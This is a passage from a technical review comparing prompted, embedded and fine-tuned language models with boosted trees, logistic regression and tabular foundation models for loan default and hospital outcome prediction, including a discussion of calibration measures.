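Ordinary code first checked each file for warning signs, such as an instalment paid five or more days late. Most of the signs came from guidance by the European Banking Authority. Jev then received the application and the list of signs instead of raw rows. It gave one probability that the applicant's occupation suggested trouble and another that the applicant would have difficulty repaying, and the score was the product of the two.

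Jev can distinguish between applicants whom a simple count of warning signs rates the same. For example, two Home Credit applicants had the late-instalment sign and no other. One was a labourer with a year in the job who had paid 5 of 19 instalments late. The other had worked for the state in the police sector for 13 years and had paid 1 of 34 late. Jev scored the labourer 0.187 and the state employee 0.010, and only the labourer ran into difficulties. Overall, though, the separate question about occupation made little difference. Dropping it lowered performance by 0.001 on Home Credit and 0.007 on LendingClub, and neither loss was clearly different from zero.

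A random sample of 1,000 labelled loans contains only about 80 bad loans at Home Credit's rate and 130 at LendingClub's, far short of the FDIC's usual 1,000 bad loans. On Home Credit, all three conventional models were ahead of Jev by the time the labelled set reached 10,000 loans, roughly 800 of them bad. The language model did better against them on LendingClub, where only TabPFN was ahead at 10,000 loans and the other two needed the full set to pass Jev. The test used an old version of TabPFN. Baesens and colleagues put that generation 0.025 behind TabPFN-3 on average, so the newer model might well have caught up sooner.

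Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, looked for the same crossover on 18 public tables, including the Taiwanese card data and the German credit data. Between them, 126 students tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, on each table with eight kinds of prompt. Ding then calculated how many labelled rows a conventional model needed to beat the best of the eight prompts. In 86% of the pairings of a table with a conventional method, the table already had enough labelled rows. Where the crossover fell within the range tested, it typically came at about 6% of the training rows.

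The students asked for yes-or-no answers, which give a crude ranking. Asking for probabilities raised the language models' AUC by a median of 0.04, so the true crossover comes somewhat later. More examples in the prompt would not have moved the crossover far, because error fell when the prompt went from no examples to five and then stayed nearly flat up to 20.

### Would a stronger model close the gap?

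None of these loan tests used a top model from late 2026. In Visa's tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did badly when given no examples, but the task involved a rare class of card transactions. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on loans.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a larger model isn't enough. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, put whole training tables into the prompt of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models early that year. They varied the number of columns by mixing the original ones together at random, which keeps much of the information while changing how many numbers the model has to process. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as they added columns. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most of the datasets than always predicting the most common class. Rounding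 the numbers made no difference, and Claude could find and copy the right column out of 60, so the usual explanations, long numbers and trouble locating a column, don't account for the failure.

A full credit file has far more than 16 columns. But mixing the columns removed their meaning, and with it the one advantage that a language model has in credit, its knowledge of what a missed payment implies. The datasets were also small and general, and Garnelo's company develops a tabular foundation model. *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting which start-ups will raise a major funding round, also tested models on numbers whose labels had been removed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.725 there, against 0.825 for logistic regression. These results are better evidence of how language models perform without column names than of how well they predict loan default.

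Garnelo and Czarnecki also barred Claude from running code. If allowed to run code, a strong model could fit a boosted tree to the lender's data and would probably do it well. The lender would then be using a conventional model built by a language model, which raises fewer of the problems in this field.

### Fine-tuned models and lenders' own data

If prompting a language model doesn't predict default well enough, a lender with many labelled loans can fine-tune one. An early example was CALM (2023). Feng, Dai and colleagues trained it on labelled credit data written as instructions and compared it with GPT-4. Bolder claims followed for models fine-tuned on all kinds of tables. One of them, Tabula-8B, was reported to beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), later work found that the same base model, trained to follow instructions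 but not trained on tables, reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy, and that Tabula-8B's training set contained test data.

Results on lenders' private data are rarer and more useful. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the Canadian investment company Wealthsimple, used credit bureau records on about a million people. The task was to predict whether someone who opened a new credit card would fall 90 days behind, or have the debt written off, within 18 months. Fewer than 5% of these people did.

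Bureau records arrive as dense strings of codes. Lenders normally buy ready-made features calculated from them, and the cost limits how many they use. LendNova goes around this in four steps:

1. A program splits each record into fields and groups them into accounts, applications for credit and debts in collection.
2. It translates each group into plain English, which the researchers call a "credit story".
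3. Three copies of FinBERT, a small language model pretrained on financial text, turn the stories into embeddings.
4. A small neural network combines the embeddings with a summary of the dates and outputs the probability of default.

The bureau's credit score had an AUC of about 0.8 on these people. LendNova's sixth and best version came within 3.63% of that, or roughly 0.77. This is respectable for a system without hand-made features, but still below a score the lender can buy. Shamsi and colleagues report no boosted trees on the same records, so it is unclear whether the language model extracted more from the raw file than a conventional model would have. They expect the main benefit to be savings on bureau features but keep the figures confidential.

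### Tabular foundation models

The strongest results on loan data come from tabular foundation models. Baesens and colleagues tested nine of them, and no language models, on 14 datasets. The datasets range from 1,000 German applicants to 532,428 loans, with default rates between 6.7% and 40%. Two are proprietary, and the public ones include the Taiwanese card data and Home Credit. The researchers tuned the boosted trees with 20 trials on each split of the data and ran the foundation models without tuning.

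| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 |
| TabICLv2 (another tabular foundation model) | 0.760 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 |
| LightGBM | 0.747 |
| Random forest | 0.739 |
| XGBoost | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13, all but Home Credit, one of the largest. Its lead over CatBoost was small. Baesens and colleagues treated differences of up to 0.01 as too small to matter, and on that basis estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better and a 43% probability that the two are practically equal. The original TabPFN, also a foundation model, averaged 0.703, below logistic regression.

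TabPFN-3's lead grew when defaults were rare. On six large datasets, the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of the remaining cases were defaults. TabPFN-3 still had an AUC of 0.718, while CatBoost fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression. Lenders to safe borrowers also have few defaults to learn from, and might otherwise try a language model for that reason.

### What an AUC gap means for a loan book

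An AUC of 0.67 instead of 0.73 means that the lender ranks six more of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer in the wrong order. As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 20% of them would default, and the lender approves the 7,000 with the lowest scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width, so the AUC determines how far apart the curves are.

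| AUC | Defaults among 7,000 approved | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice) | 1,400 | 20.0% |
| 0.65 | 1,080 | 15.4% |
| 0.67 | 1,030 | 14.7% |
| 0.72 | 910 | 13.0% |
| 0.73 | 880 | 12.6% |
| 0.79 | 720 | 10.3% |

The drop from LightGBM's 0.73 to Gemma's 0.67 adds about 150 defaults, or 17%. The drop from the random forest's 0.79 to Claude's 0.72 adds about 190, or 26%. A lender could instead keep the default rate the same by approving fewer people. In the first case, holding it at 12.6% would mean approving about 5,300 applicants instead of 7,000, and most of the 1,700 additional applicants refused would have repaid.

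The top row is the relevant comparison for a new lender with no labelled loans. A model with an AUC of 0.65, roughly what Jev achieved on LendingClub, would avoid about 320 of the 1,400 defaults.

Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, and the results change with the default rate and the cut-off, so these figures only indicate the scale. Even so, the price of scoring matters little compared with the losses from additional defaults. If the lender loses $5,000 on each default, 150 additional defaults cost $750,000, or $75 per applicant, while a language model's score with a written explanation costs less than a cent.

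## Do language models predict clinical outcomes as well as conventional models?

In hospitals, as in lending, a conventional model fitted to thousands of past cases ranks people better than a prompted language model does. When a language model only turns the record into an embedding, the results are about as good as a conventional model's. In a November 2026 study, a fine-tuned language model predicted all four outcomes better than XGBoost did, though XGBoost had less information.

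### Turning a patient's record into a row or a text

A health record starts out as a long list of dated events rather than a table row. Each event has a code for a diagnosis, drug, test or procedure, and sometimes a measured value. For example, a patient might have a three-year-old diagnosis of heart failure and two prescriptions this year for furosemide, a diuretic. Over three tests this year, the patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, rose from 1.1 to 1.9 to 2.8 mg/dL, so the kidneys are getting worse.

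The usual way to make a row is to count events in the patient's record. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) sorted every diagnosis and drug into one of 388 broad categories, such as ischaemic heart disease or beta blockers. It counted the events in each category over the past year and, separately, over all earlier years, which gives 776 columns. Our patient gets a 1 for heart disease in earlier years, a 2 for diuretics in the past year and zeros elsewhere. The creatinine tests are left out because the study used only diagnoses and drugs. A table that counted tests without including their values would show that there were three, but not the decline.

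The alternative is to write the events out as text. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, a study with the same first author as TabLLM, used a plain list with one line per code:

```
Creatinine (mg/dL): 2.8
furosemide 40 MG Oral Tablet
Heart failure
```

The list included only the latest occurrence of each code so that it would fit into 8,192 tokens. As a result, the input can show that creatinine is high but not that it was normal a few months earlier. A complete timeline would keep the trend, but it gets long. In the Boston hospital data used in *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026), an admission averaged 12,800 tokens, and one in ten exceeded 48,000.

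Some of these losses have little effect on accuracy. Adding dates to the list lowered the average AUC slightly, from 0.769 to 0.765, whereas keeping the first occurrence of each code instead of the latest lowered it to 0.721. Gao and colleagues found that merging codes into broad categories improved their count models on every task. Measured values matter more. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) reports that removing them from the text lowered AUCs on all four tasks, while removing the time between events made little difference.

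### Prompted models

Language models did poorly in early tests. *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that they could not beat traditional models at predicting death in hospital, length of stay and readmission. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) came to the same conclusion with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models were already old by 2025, so the 2026 tests are a better guide.

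Three of them used MIMIC-IV, a public set of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The table shows AUCs for a language model prompted without labelled examples and for the best conventional or specialised model in the same comparison.

| Study and prompted model | Outcome | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Death in hospital | 0.81 | 0.94 |
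| | Readmission | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Shin and Kim, Llama 3.3 70B | Death in hospital | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| | Stay over 7 days | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| | Readmission | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Lee and colleagues, MedJev | Death in hospital | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | Stay over 7 days | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| | Readmission | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| | Admission from emergency, at triage | 0.75 | 0.81 |

(For Shin and Kim, the trained model is LightGBM on counts.)

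Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *ClinicRealm*, with 15 generative language models. GPT-4o predicted death better than GPT-5 once it had a more detailed prompt with in-context examples, scoring 0.86. That was higher than the best conventional model fitted to only ten patients (0.80), but well below the fully trained ones. The test set had only 200 patients. The death task also used data from the whole stay, up to discharge or death, so it measures how well a model recognises that a patient has died rather than forecasts a death.

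MedJev looks like the exception. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026, *MedJev*) built it from an open imitation of Jev, the yes-or-no model from the loan tests, and trained it further on the Boston hospital's clinical notes, but not on labelled outcomes. Training on the notes may have helped, but it doesn't fully explain the results, since the general model underneath, Qwen3.5 9B, reached 0.90 on predicting death without it.

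The trained models in that study were trained on at most 1,000 labelled cases. About 2% of the patients died, so 1,000 admissions contain only about 20 deaths. Shin and Kim fitted LightGBM to far more admissions from the same hospital and reached 0.95 when predicting death from the first 24 hours. The two studies selected their patients differently, but MedJev's lead would probably disappear with enough data. On other outcomes, XGBoost matched MedJev with about 100 labelled cases for emergency admission two hours after arrival, 200 for admission at triage and 1,000 for readmission.

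Lee and colleagues suggest that training matters more for outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates. That makes sense, because textbooks cover why low blood pressure and high lactate are dangerous, but not how readily one Boston emergency department admits people with chest pain.

In Shin and Kim's test, asking Llama to reason before answering lowered its average AUC over the three outcomes from 0.66 to 0.57. One possible cause is that, after reasoning, the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, so patients with the same answer get similar scores and are hard to rank.

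GPT-5.1, a stronger model than Llama, also struggled with measurements taken at irregular times, such as vital signs and laboratory results. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared it with GRU-D, a neural network designed for such data, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks true cases near the top. GPT-5.1 scored 7 points out of 100 lower than GRU-D on one dataset and 47 points lower on another.

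### The same models with doctors' notes

Prompted models do much better when they can read notes. In the ClinicRealm test, GPT-5 scored 0.66 on readmission from the structured record and 0.86 from the discharge summary. Given both, it scored 0.74, so the table dragged the notes down. (The 0.86 may flatter it. The study counted death within 30 days as a readmission, and a discharge summary often makes it plain that a patient is dying.)

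A study at two US hospitals gives a more realistic idea of what notes add. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, predicted which patients sent home from the emergency department would return within nine days and need admission. Only about 1% did. A language model used the notes and the structured record to summarise how ill each patient was, then predicted the outcome.

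At Weill Cornell, Gemini 2.5 Flash with three examples per class scored 0.746, compared with 0.723 for CatBoost on structured data alone. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini scored 0.789, compared with 0.799 for logistic regression on structured data. The Vanderbilt difference was not statistically significant, and the sample of 10,000 visits included only 106 returns. Liu and colleagues think Vanderbilt's structured data already contained most of the useful information, so the notes added little.

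Gemini and CatBoost often missed different patients. Of 231 returns in a shared test set, both models caught 134, Gemini alone caught 30 and CatBoost alone caught 38. This is a stronger reason to combine two models than the credit card study gives, where Claude and the random forest saw the same columns. But Gemini's summaries need checking, because about 24% of them contained at least one clinical fact that the record didn't support.

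Adding more examples to the prompt does not reliably help. It raised Gemini's AUC from 0.703 to 0.746 at Weill Cornell but did not consistently raise it at Vanderbilt. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a prompt without examples predicted death in cancer patients about as well as text classifiers fitted to 264 to 1,733 labelled records. Adding similar past patients to the prompt made its predictions worse than those of the classifiers.

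### Embeddings on 15 tasks

A hospital can also use the language model's embedding of a record instead of its answer. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark with the records of 6,739 patients from Stanford. Its 15 tasks cover hospital operations (long stays, readmission and transfer to intensive care), laboratory results, new diagnoses and chest X-ray findings. The researchers ran each record through Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings.

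They compared it with two alternatives. The first was CLMBR, a specialised model for patient records. It has the same basic architecture as a language model but was trained on sequences of medical codes from 2.57 million Stanford patients. The second was boosted trees trained on a good set of counts that included measured values and several time windows.

As an external check, the researchers repeated the comparison on 387,464 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The tasks there were to predict death, hospitalisation and 23 diseases over the next year.

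| AUC | Embeddings | CLMBR | Counts and boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRSHOT: operations | 0.797 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| EHRSHOT: laboratory results | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| EHRSHOT: new diagnoses | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.758 |
| EHRSHOT: chest X-rays | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.686 |
| **EHRSHOT average** | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.777 |
| UK Biobank: death | 0.811 | 0.801 | 0.780 |
| UK Biobank: hospitalisation | 0.698 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
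| UK Biobank: new diagnoses | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.634 |
| **UK Biobank average** | 0.751 | 0.736 | 0.708 |

At Stanford, the language model, the count-based model and CLMBR performed about equally well. The language model's embeddings were significantly better than the counts on two tasks and significantly worse on three. It is impressive that a general language model matched CLMBR without training on medical records, since CLMBR was trained on Stanford's own. Combining the language model's embeddings with CLMBR's raised the average score to 0.788, so each contained information that the other lacked. The language model was much slower, taking almost 22 hours to process the whole benchmark, compared with six minutes for CLMBR.

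In Britain, the embeddings outperformed CLMBR and the count model for two reasons. First, CLMBR has a fixed vocabulary, and only 16% of the Biobank's codes could be matched to it. Restricting the language model to those codes lowered its average from 0.751 to 0.743, a drop of about half its lead over CLMBR. Second, the count model did badly on new diagnoses, which Hegselmann and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fitting boosted trees when very few people have the disease. A logistic regression on the same counts might have done better, just as logistic regression outperformed CatBoost on loans with very few defaults.

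The same study gives the clearest comparison of designs because it also prompted and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a close relative of the embedding model, on the Stanford tasks. Prompting gave an average AUC of 0.611, or 0.636 with two examples. Fine-tuning on 128 examples per class gave 0.719. A logistic regression on embeddings from the unmodified embedding model, fitted to the same number of examples, gave 0.733. Poor results from prompting therefore don't mean that the model doesn't encode the relevant information.

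The gap was narrower in the cancer study, where a classifier fitted to the language model's internal state beat the model's own answer by 0.011.

Embeddings have also done well at sorting completed hospital admissions into seven diagnosis categories. In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a classifier on language-model embeddings got 89.3% right using only structured data, compared with 81.6% for XGBoost. The scoring also accepted mix-ups within two pairs of closely related diagnoses. The input covered the entire stay, so the result suggests that embeddings can help with coding finished admissions, but it is weak evidence that they can predict what will happen to a patient.

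### A pipeline of agents

Gao and colleagues used the Stanford benchmark for a different contest. They compared counts and CLMBR with a "mixture of agents", in which one language model passes its output to another. It works like this:

1. Write the record as a string of events, such as "Cholangitis at 66".
2. Ask a language model, Qwen2.5 14B in the best version, for a short summary with a risk level, the factors for and against, and a justification.
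3. Give the summary to a much smaller text model fitted to labelled cases, which makes the prediction.

For one 66-year-old, the summary listed a blocked bile duct and a bile duct infection and rated the risk of pancreatic cancer as moderate. The patient was later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer.

Each of the eight tasks had between about 2,300 and 3,900 patients. The scores below are for the earliest eligible visit of each patient, with the best version of each method:

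| AUC | Counts | CLMBR | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | **0.816** | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | **0.844** | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission | 0.741 | 0.696 | **0.776** |
| Pancreatic cancer | **0.917** | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| High blood pressure | **0.729** | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | **0.770** |
| High blood lipids | **0.732** | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | **0.837** |

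Models trained on counts scored higher than the agents on five tasks and lower on three. Their lead in predicting transfer to intensive care was only 0.0004. The tabular foundation model TabPFN achieved four of the five winning scores for counts, and LightGBM achieved the fifth.

The evidence for the agents' three wins varies in strength. The heart attack win is tiny, and it reversed when Gao and colleagues used each patient's latest visit instead of the earliest. The readmission win is larger, at 0.035, but they didn't test it on the latest visits because hardly any of those led to a readmission. The lupus win is by far the largest, and it held on both sets of visits. But the benchmark's test portion contains only about 20 lupus cases, and on the earliest visits the agents had a slightly lower area under the precision-recall curve than the counts (0.093 against 0.118). The agents were better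 at ranking lupus patients above others overall, but no better at putting them at the top of the list, which is what a clinic with limited appointments would want.

### Fine-tuning on a hospital's own records

The best results for language models come from training them on many records. Gupta and colleagues developed a method called tEHR, in which they wrote out the MIMIC-IV records as text and trained the open model Mistral-7B to predict the next token in the timelines of about 290,000 patients, without any labelled outcomes. They then added a small classifier on top of the model and trained the two together on one outcome at a time.

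| AUC | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| Mistral, trained to write the answer | 0.811 | 0.668 | 0.786 | 0.724 |
| XGBoost on counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| CLMBR, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Transformer on codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
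| tEHR | **0.887** | **0.794** | **0.932** | **0.775** |

tEHR beat XGBoost by between 0.03 and 0.08. That is a real advantage, but part of it comes from the inputs. XGBoost received only the number of times each code appeared, with no laboratory values and no order of events. A fairer opponent is the transformer on codes, a smaller network trained on the same patients with values and times included. Against that, tEHR's lead was 0.01 to 0.02.

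The kind of fine-tuning also matters. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the first stage of training and only taught Mistral to produce the right answer token, much as TabLLM did with T0, the model performed worse than XGBoost on all four outcomes (second row).

To test how much the words contributed, the researchers gave the same Mistral model a new, meaningless token for each medical code in place of its description. The AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.772 for death in intensive care, but only from 0.775 to 0.766 for readmission. The larger drop probably overstates how much descriptions help in general, since the smaller transformer also worked from codes and reached 0.866. More likely, a large language model needs words to use what it has already learned, while a network built for codes can learn much of the same from the records.

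Other fine-tuned systems also beat strong baselines by small margins. Shin and Kim combined a small language model with a network that takes codes as input. The combination averaged 0.879 over their three outcomes, compared with 0.864 for LightGBM on counts, and most of the gain came from readmission. The fine-tuned model in *TRIAGE* averaged 0.873 on five datasets, compared with 0.870 for the best specialised network. Fine-tuning can also make up for a model's smaller size, as in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), where an open model fine-tuned on clinical notes slightly outperformed a prompted GPT-5.

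These gains require more computing. The first stage of training tEHR took about 85 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and training it to predict a single outcome, death in intensive care, took another 26. The trained model needs 0.3 seconds per patient, compared with 0.0002 for XGBoost. That difference wouldn't be noticeable at the bedside, but a hospital would need someone to maintain the larger system.

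### When descriptions of codes help

Text descriptions are most useful when a model can't learn what a code means from the labelled data. This happens when there are few labelled patients, when a code is rare, or when the model is used at a new hospital that uses different codes.

In the Stanford data, the language-model embeddings outperformed counts mainly when there were few labelled patients. With eight labelled examples per class, the embeddings were significantly better on 8 of the 15 tasks and worse on none. With 64 per class, they were better on one and worse on two. The advantage with few examples was much smaller in the UK Biobank, where the embeddings were significantly better on only 2 of 25 tasks.

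Rare codes are a similar problem. If three patients in the training data have a particular liver tumour, a count model learns almost nothing from that column, whereas a language model can connect the tumour's name with other liver cancers. Sorting codes into broad categories gives count models some of the same benefit, which may be why it helped Gao and colleagues on every task. But it requires a reliable map from codes to categories. Gupta and colleagues also worked with records from British general practices that contained more than 241,000 different codes. They found no map from these codes to CLMBR's vocabulary, so they couldn't run CLMBR on the records. tEHR needed only the codes' descriptions, and it predicted pancreatic cancer a year ahead better than the other models they tried.

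To test how code descriptions affect transfer, Shin and Kim trained models on the Boston records and tested them at Stanford without retraining. For readmission, a network trained on code descriptions scored 0.631, while one trained only on the code numbers scored 0.557. For death and long stays, the descriptions made almost no difference.

Clinical notes are already text, and readmission models that use them seem to transfer well between hospitals. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on readmissions in New York scored within 1.2 points of one fine-tuned in Boston when both were tested on Boston patients.

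Transfer is less useful if the new hospital has its own labelled records. Shin and Kim's imported language model scored 0.640 on readmission at Stanford and 0.758 on long stays. Gao and colleagues' count models, fitted to Stanford patients, scored 0.741 and 0.816. The gap is only approximate because the two studies prepared the data differently. However, the count models had data on fewer than 4,000 patients and used only diagnoses and drugs.

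## Can the scores be read as probabilities?

Lenders and hospitals usually can't treat a prompted language model's score as a probability until they have compared it with recorded outcomes and corrected it. For example, MedJev ranked hospital patients by risk of death at least as well as XGBoost fitted to 1,000 cases. But Lee and colleagues found that MedJev's predicted risk averaged 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died. Fine-tuned models come much closer to the true rates.

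### Where the probability itself matters

A lender that simply wants to refuse the riskiest 30% of applicants needs only a ranking. To set a price, it needs the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × amount lent × share lost on default

If the lender loses 60% of a $10,000 loan on default, a score of 0.60 implies an expected loss of $3,600. The interest has to cover that amount. Banks also set aside money for expected losses (loss provisions), so a score that is twice the true risk doubles the provision.

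Hospitals use probabilities to decide whom to treat. Suppose a home nurse visit costs $300 per patient and prevents one in ten readmissions, each of which costs $15,000. The visit saves an average of $1,500 times the patient's probability of readmission, so it pays for itself when that probability is above 20%. If all the scores are twice the true risk, the hospital will also send nurses to patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%, and lose money on those visits.

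### Correcting for the base rate

The base rate is the share of people in a population who have the outcome. Because defaults are rare, developers often fit models to equal numbers of defaulters and repayers, and the resulting scores are too high for a population in which most people repay. The correction multiplies the odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (base-rate odds in the population / base-rate odds in the training data)

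Among the Taiwanese card clients in the credit tests, 22.1% defaulted. For a score of 0.60 from a model fitted to half defaulters:

1. The model's odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.
2. The population's odds are 0.221/0.779 = 0.284, and the training data's odds are 1.
3. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.284 = 0.426, which is a probability of 0.426/1.426, or about 0.30.

The expected loss on the $10,000 loan is therefore about $1,800, not $3,600. The correction subtracts the same amount, 1.26, from every applicant's log-odds, so it doesn't change the ranking. It assumes that defaulters in the training data resemble defaulters in the population and that only their share differs.

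It is less clear how much to correct a prompted model's scores. Datta and Prahallad showed Claude six defaulters and six repayers, but Claude then classified only about 20% of clients as defaulters, so it had not simply adopted the 50% rate in the examples. The full correction might therefore make its scores too low. Datta and Prahallad report no measure of calibration, so the right correction is unknown. Examples do have some effect, since in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, the model's answers followed the number of deaths among the five patients in the prompt.

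### Three measures

Researchers commonly use three measures to check calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the formulas, pᵢ is person i's score and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't.

The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. It rewards good ranking as well as calibration, and its natural benchmark is the score from giving everyone the base rate.

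The expected calibration error (ECE) groups people with similar scores into bins and compares the predicted number of outcomes in each bin with the actual number:

ECE = (1/n) Σ over bins | Σ yᵢ − Σ pᵢ |

The eight invented applicants from the first section, three of whom defaulted, show how the measures differ. Here the ECE uses two bins of four applicants each, except in the last row, where all eight applicants have the same score and share one bin.

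| Predictions | AUC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.73 | 0.198 | 0.094 |
| Every score halved | 0.73 | 0.259 | 0.234 |
| 0.375 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.234 | 0 |

Halving the scores gives a worse Brier score than a constant prediction does. The constant prediction has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing between applicants. A low ECE is especially easy to get when the outcome is rare. On Lee and colleagues' death-prediction task, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of only 0.026.

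The calibration slope comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's own log-odds:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a + b × ln( p / (1 − p) )

P is the probability that fits the outcomes, b is the slope and a is the intercept. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, people with a score of 0.90 have a true risk of 0.75, and people with a score of 0.10 have a true risk of 0.25. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* reports slopes for a gradient-boosted credit model of 0.97 to 1.02 on simulated applicants and 0.87 to 1.14 on real home-equity data.

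### The census tests

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) was the first systematic test of language models as risk scorers. It tested 17 models on five prediction tasks, using records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey written out as text. The main task was to predict from ten features whether a person earned more than $50,000. People with the same ten features can have different incomes, so a good model has to express uncertainty, which exam questions with one right answer don't require.

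They obtained two scores from each model, one from the probabilities of the answer tokens "A" and "B" and one by asking it to write a probability. Where possible they compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. Results for the income task included:

| Model | ECE, tokens | ECE, written | AUC, tokens | AUC, written |
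|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Logistic regression and XGBoost, fitted to data on 1.5 million people, had ECEs of 0.03 and 0.00. Most of the larger language models ranked people better than logistic regression did (AUC 0.79), but none was nearly as well calibrated when Cruz and colleagues used token probabilities.

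Base models were underconfident and tuned models were overconfident. Token scores from base models clustered around 0.5, even for people whose income was fairly predictable. Scores from tuned models clustered near 0 and 1, even when Cruz and colleagues gave a tuned Mixtral only a person's race and place of birth, which are weak predictors of income. Instruction tuning probably teaches a model to choose a definite answer, as an exam requires, which makes its scores unsuitable as risk scores.

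Asking for a written probability improved calibration for most of the tuned models, though it usually made their ranking slightly worse. GPT-4o mini's calibration error of 0.05 is low enough to be useful. But the tuned Llama barely improved, and a different model was best calibrated on each of the five tasks, so a lender could not have known in advance which one to trust.

### Later tests and reasoning models

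*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the token-probability test to 31 tables, including medical and financial ones. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores were often too high or too low across the whole range, rather than too extreme at both ends. On a breast cancer dataset, Llama ranked cases very well (AUC 0.94) but had an ECE of 0.43.

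A model can also have a low calibration error but rank cases poorly. GPT-4o mini had a fairly low ECE of 0.10 on 30-day readmission of diabetic patients, but its AUC was 0.50, so its scores ranked patients by readmission risk no better than chance. On German credit, GPT-4o had both poor ranking and poor calibration, with an AUC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.33.

Purpose-built decision models can still be poorly calibrated. MedJev was well calibrated on three sets of medical exam and case questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 to 0.06. On patient outcomes, its ECE was 0.29 for death in hospital, 0.27 for readmission and 0.19 for long stays. The general model it was built on did worse on deaths, with an ECE of 0.43. Medical knowledge evidently isn't enough for a model to estimate the death rate at a particular hospital.

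Adding examples to the prompt can bring the average score closer to the actual rate without making the scores useful. In the study of cancer patients, about 16% died within 90 days. Adding examples lowered the share that the model predicted would die from 36% to 18% and improved the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.144 (lower is better). But giving every patient the average death rate for their type of cancer would have scored about 0.13.

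Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, may be less well calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from a prediction market. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration (ECE 0.395), and only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than predicting the base rate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can raise confidence without raising accuracy to match, though the evidence comes from small models and trick questions. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), having models review their own reasoning improved calibration overall but made Claude more overconfident.

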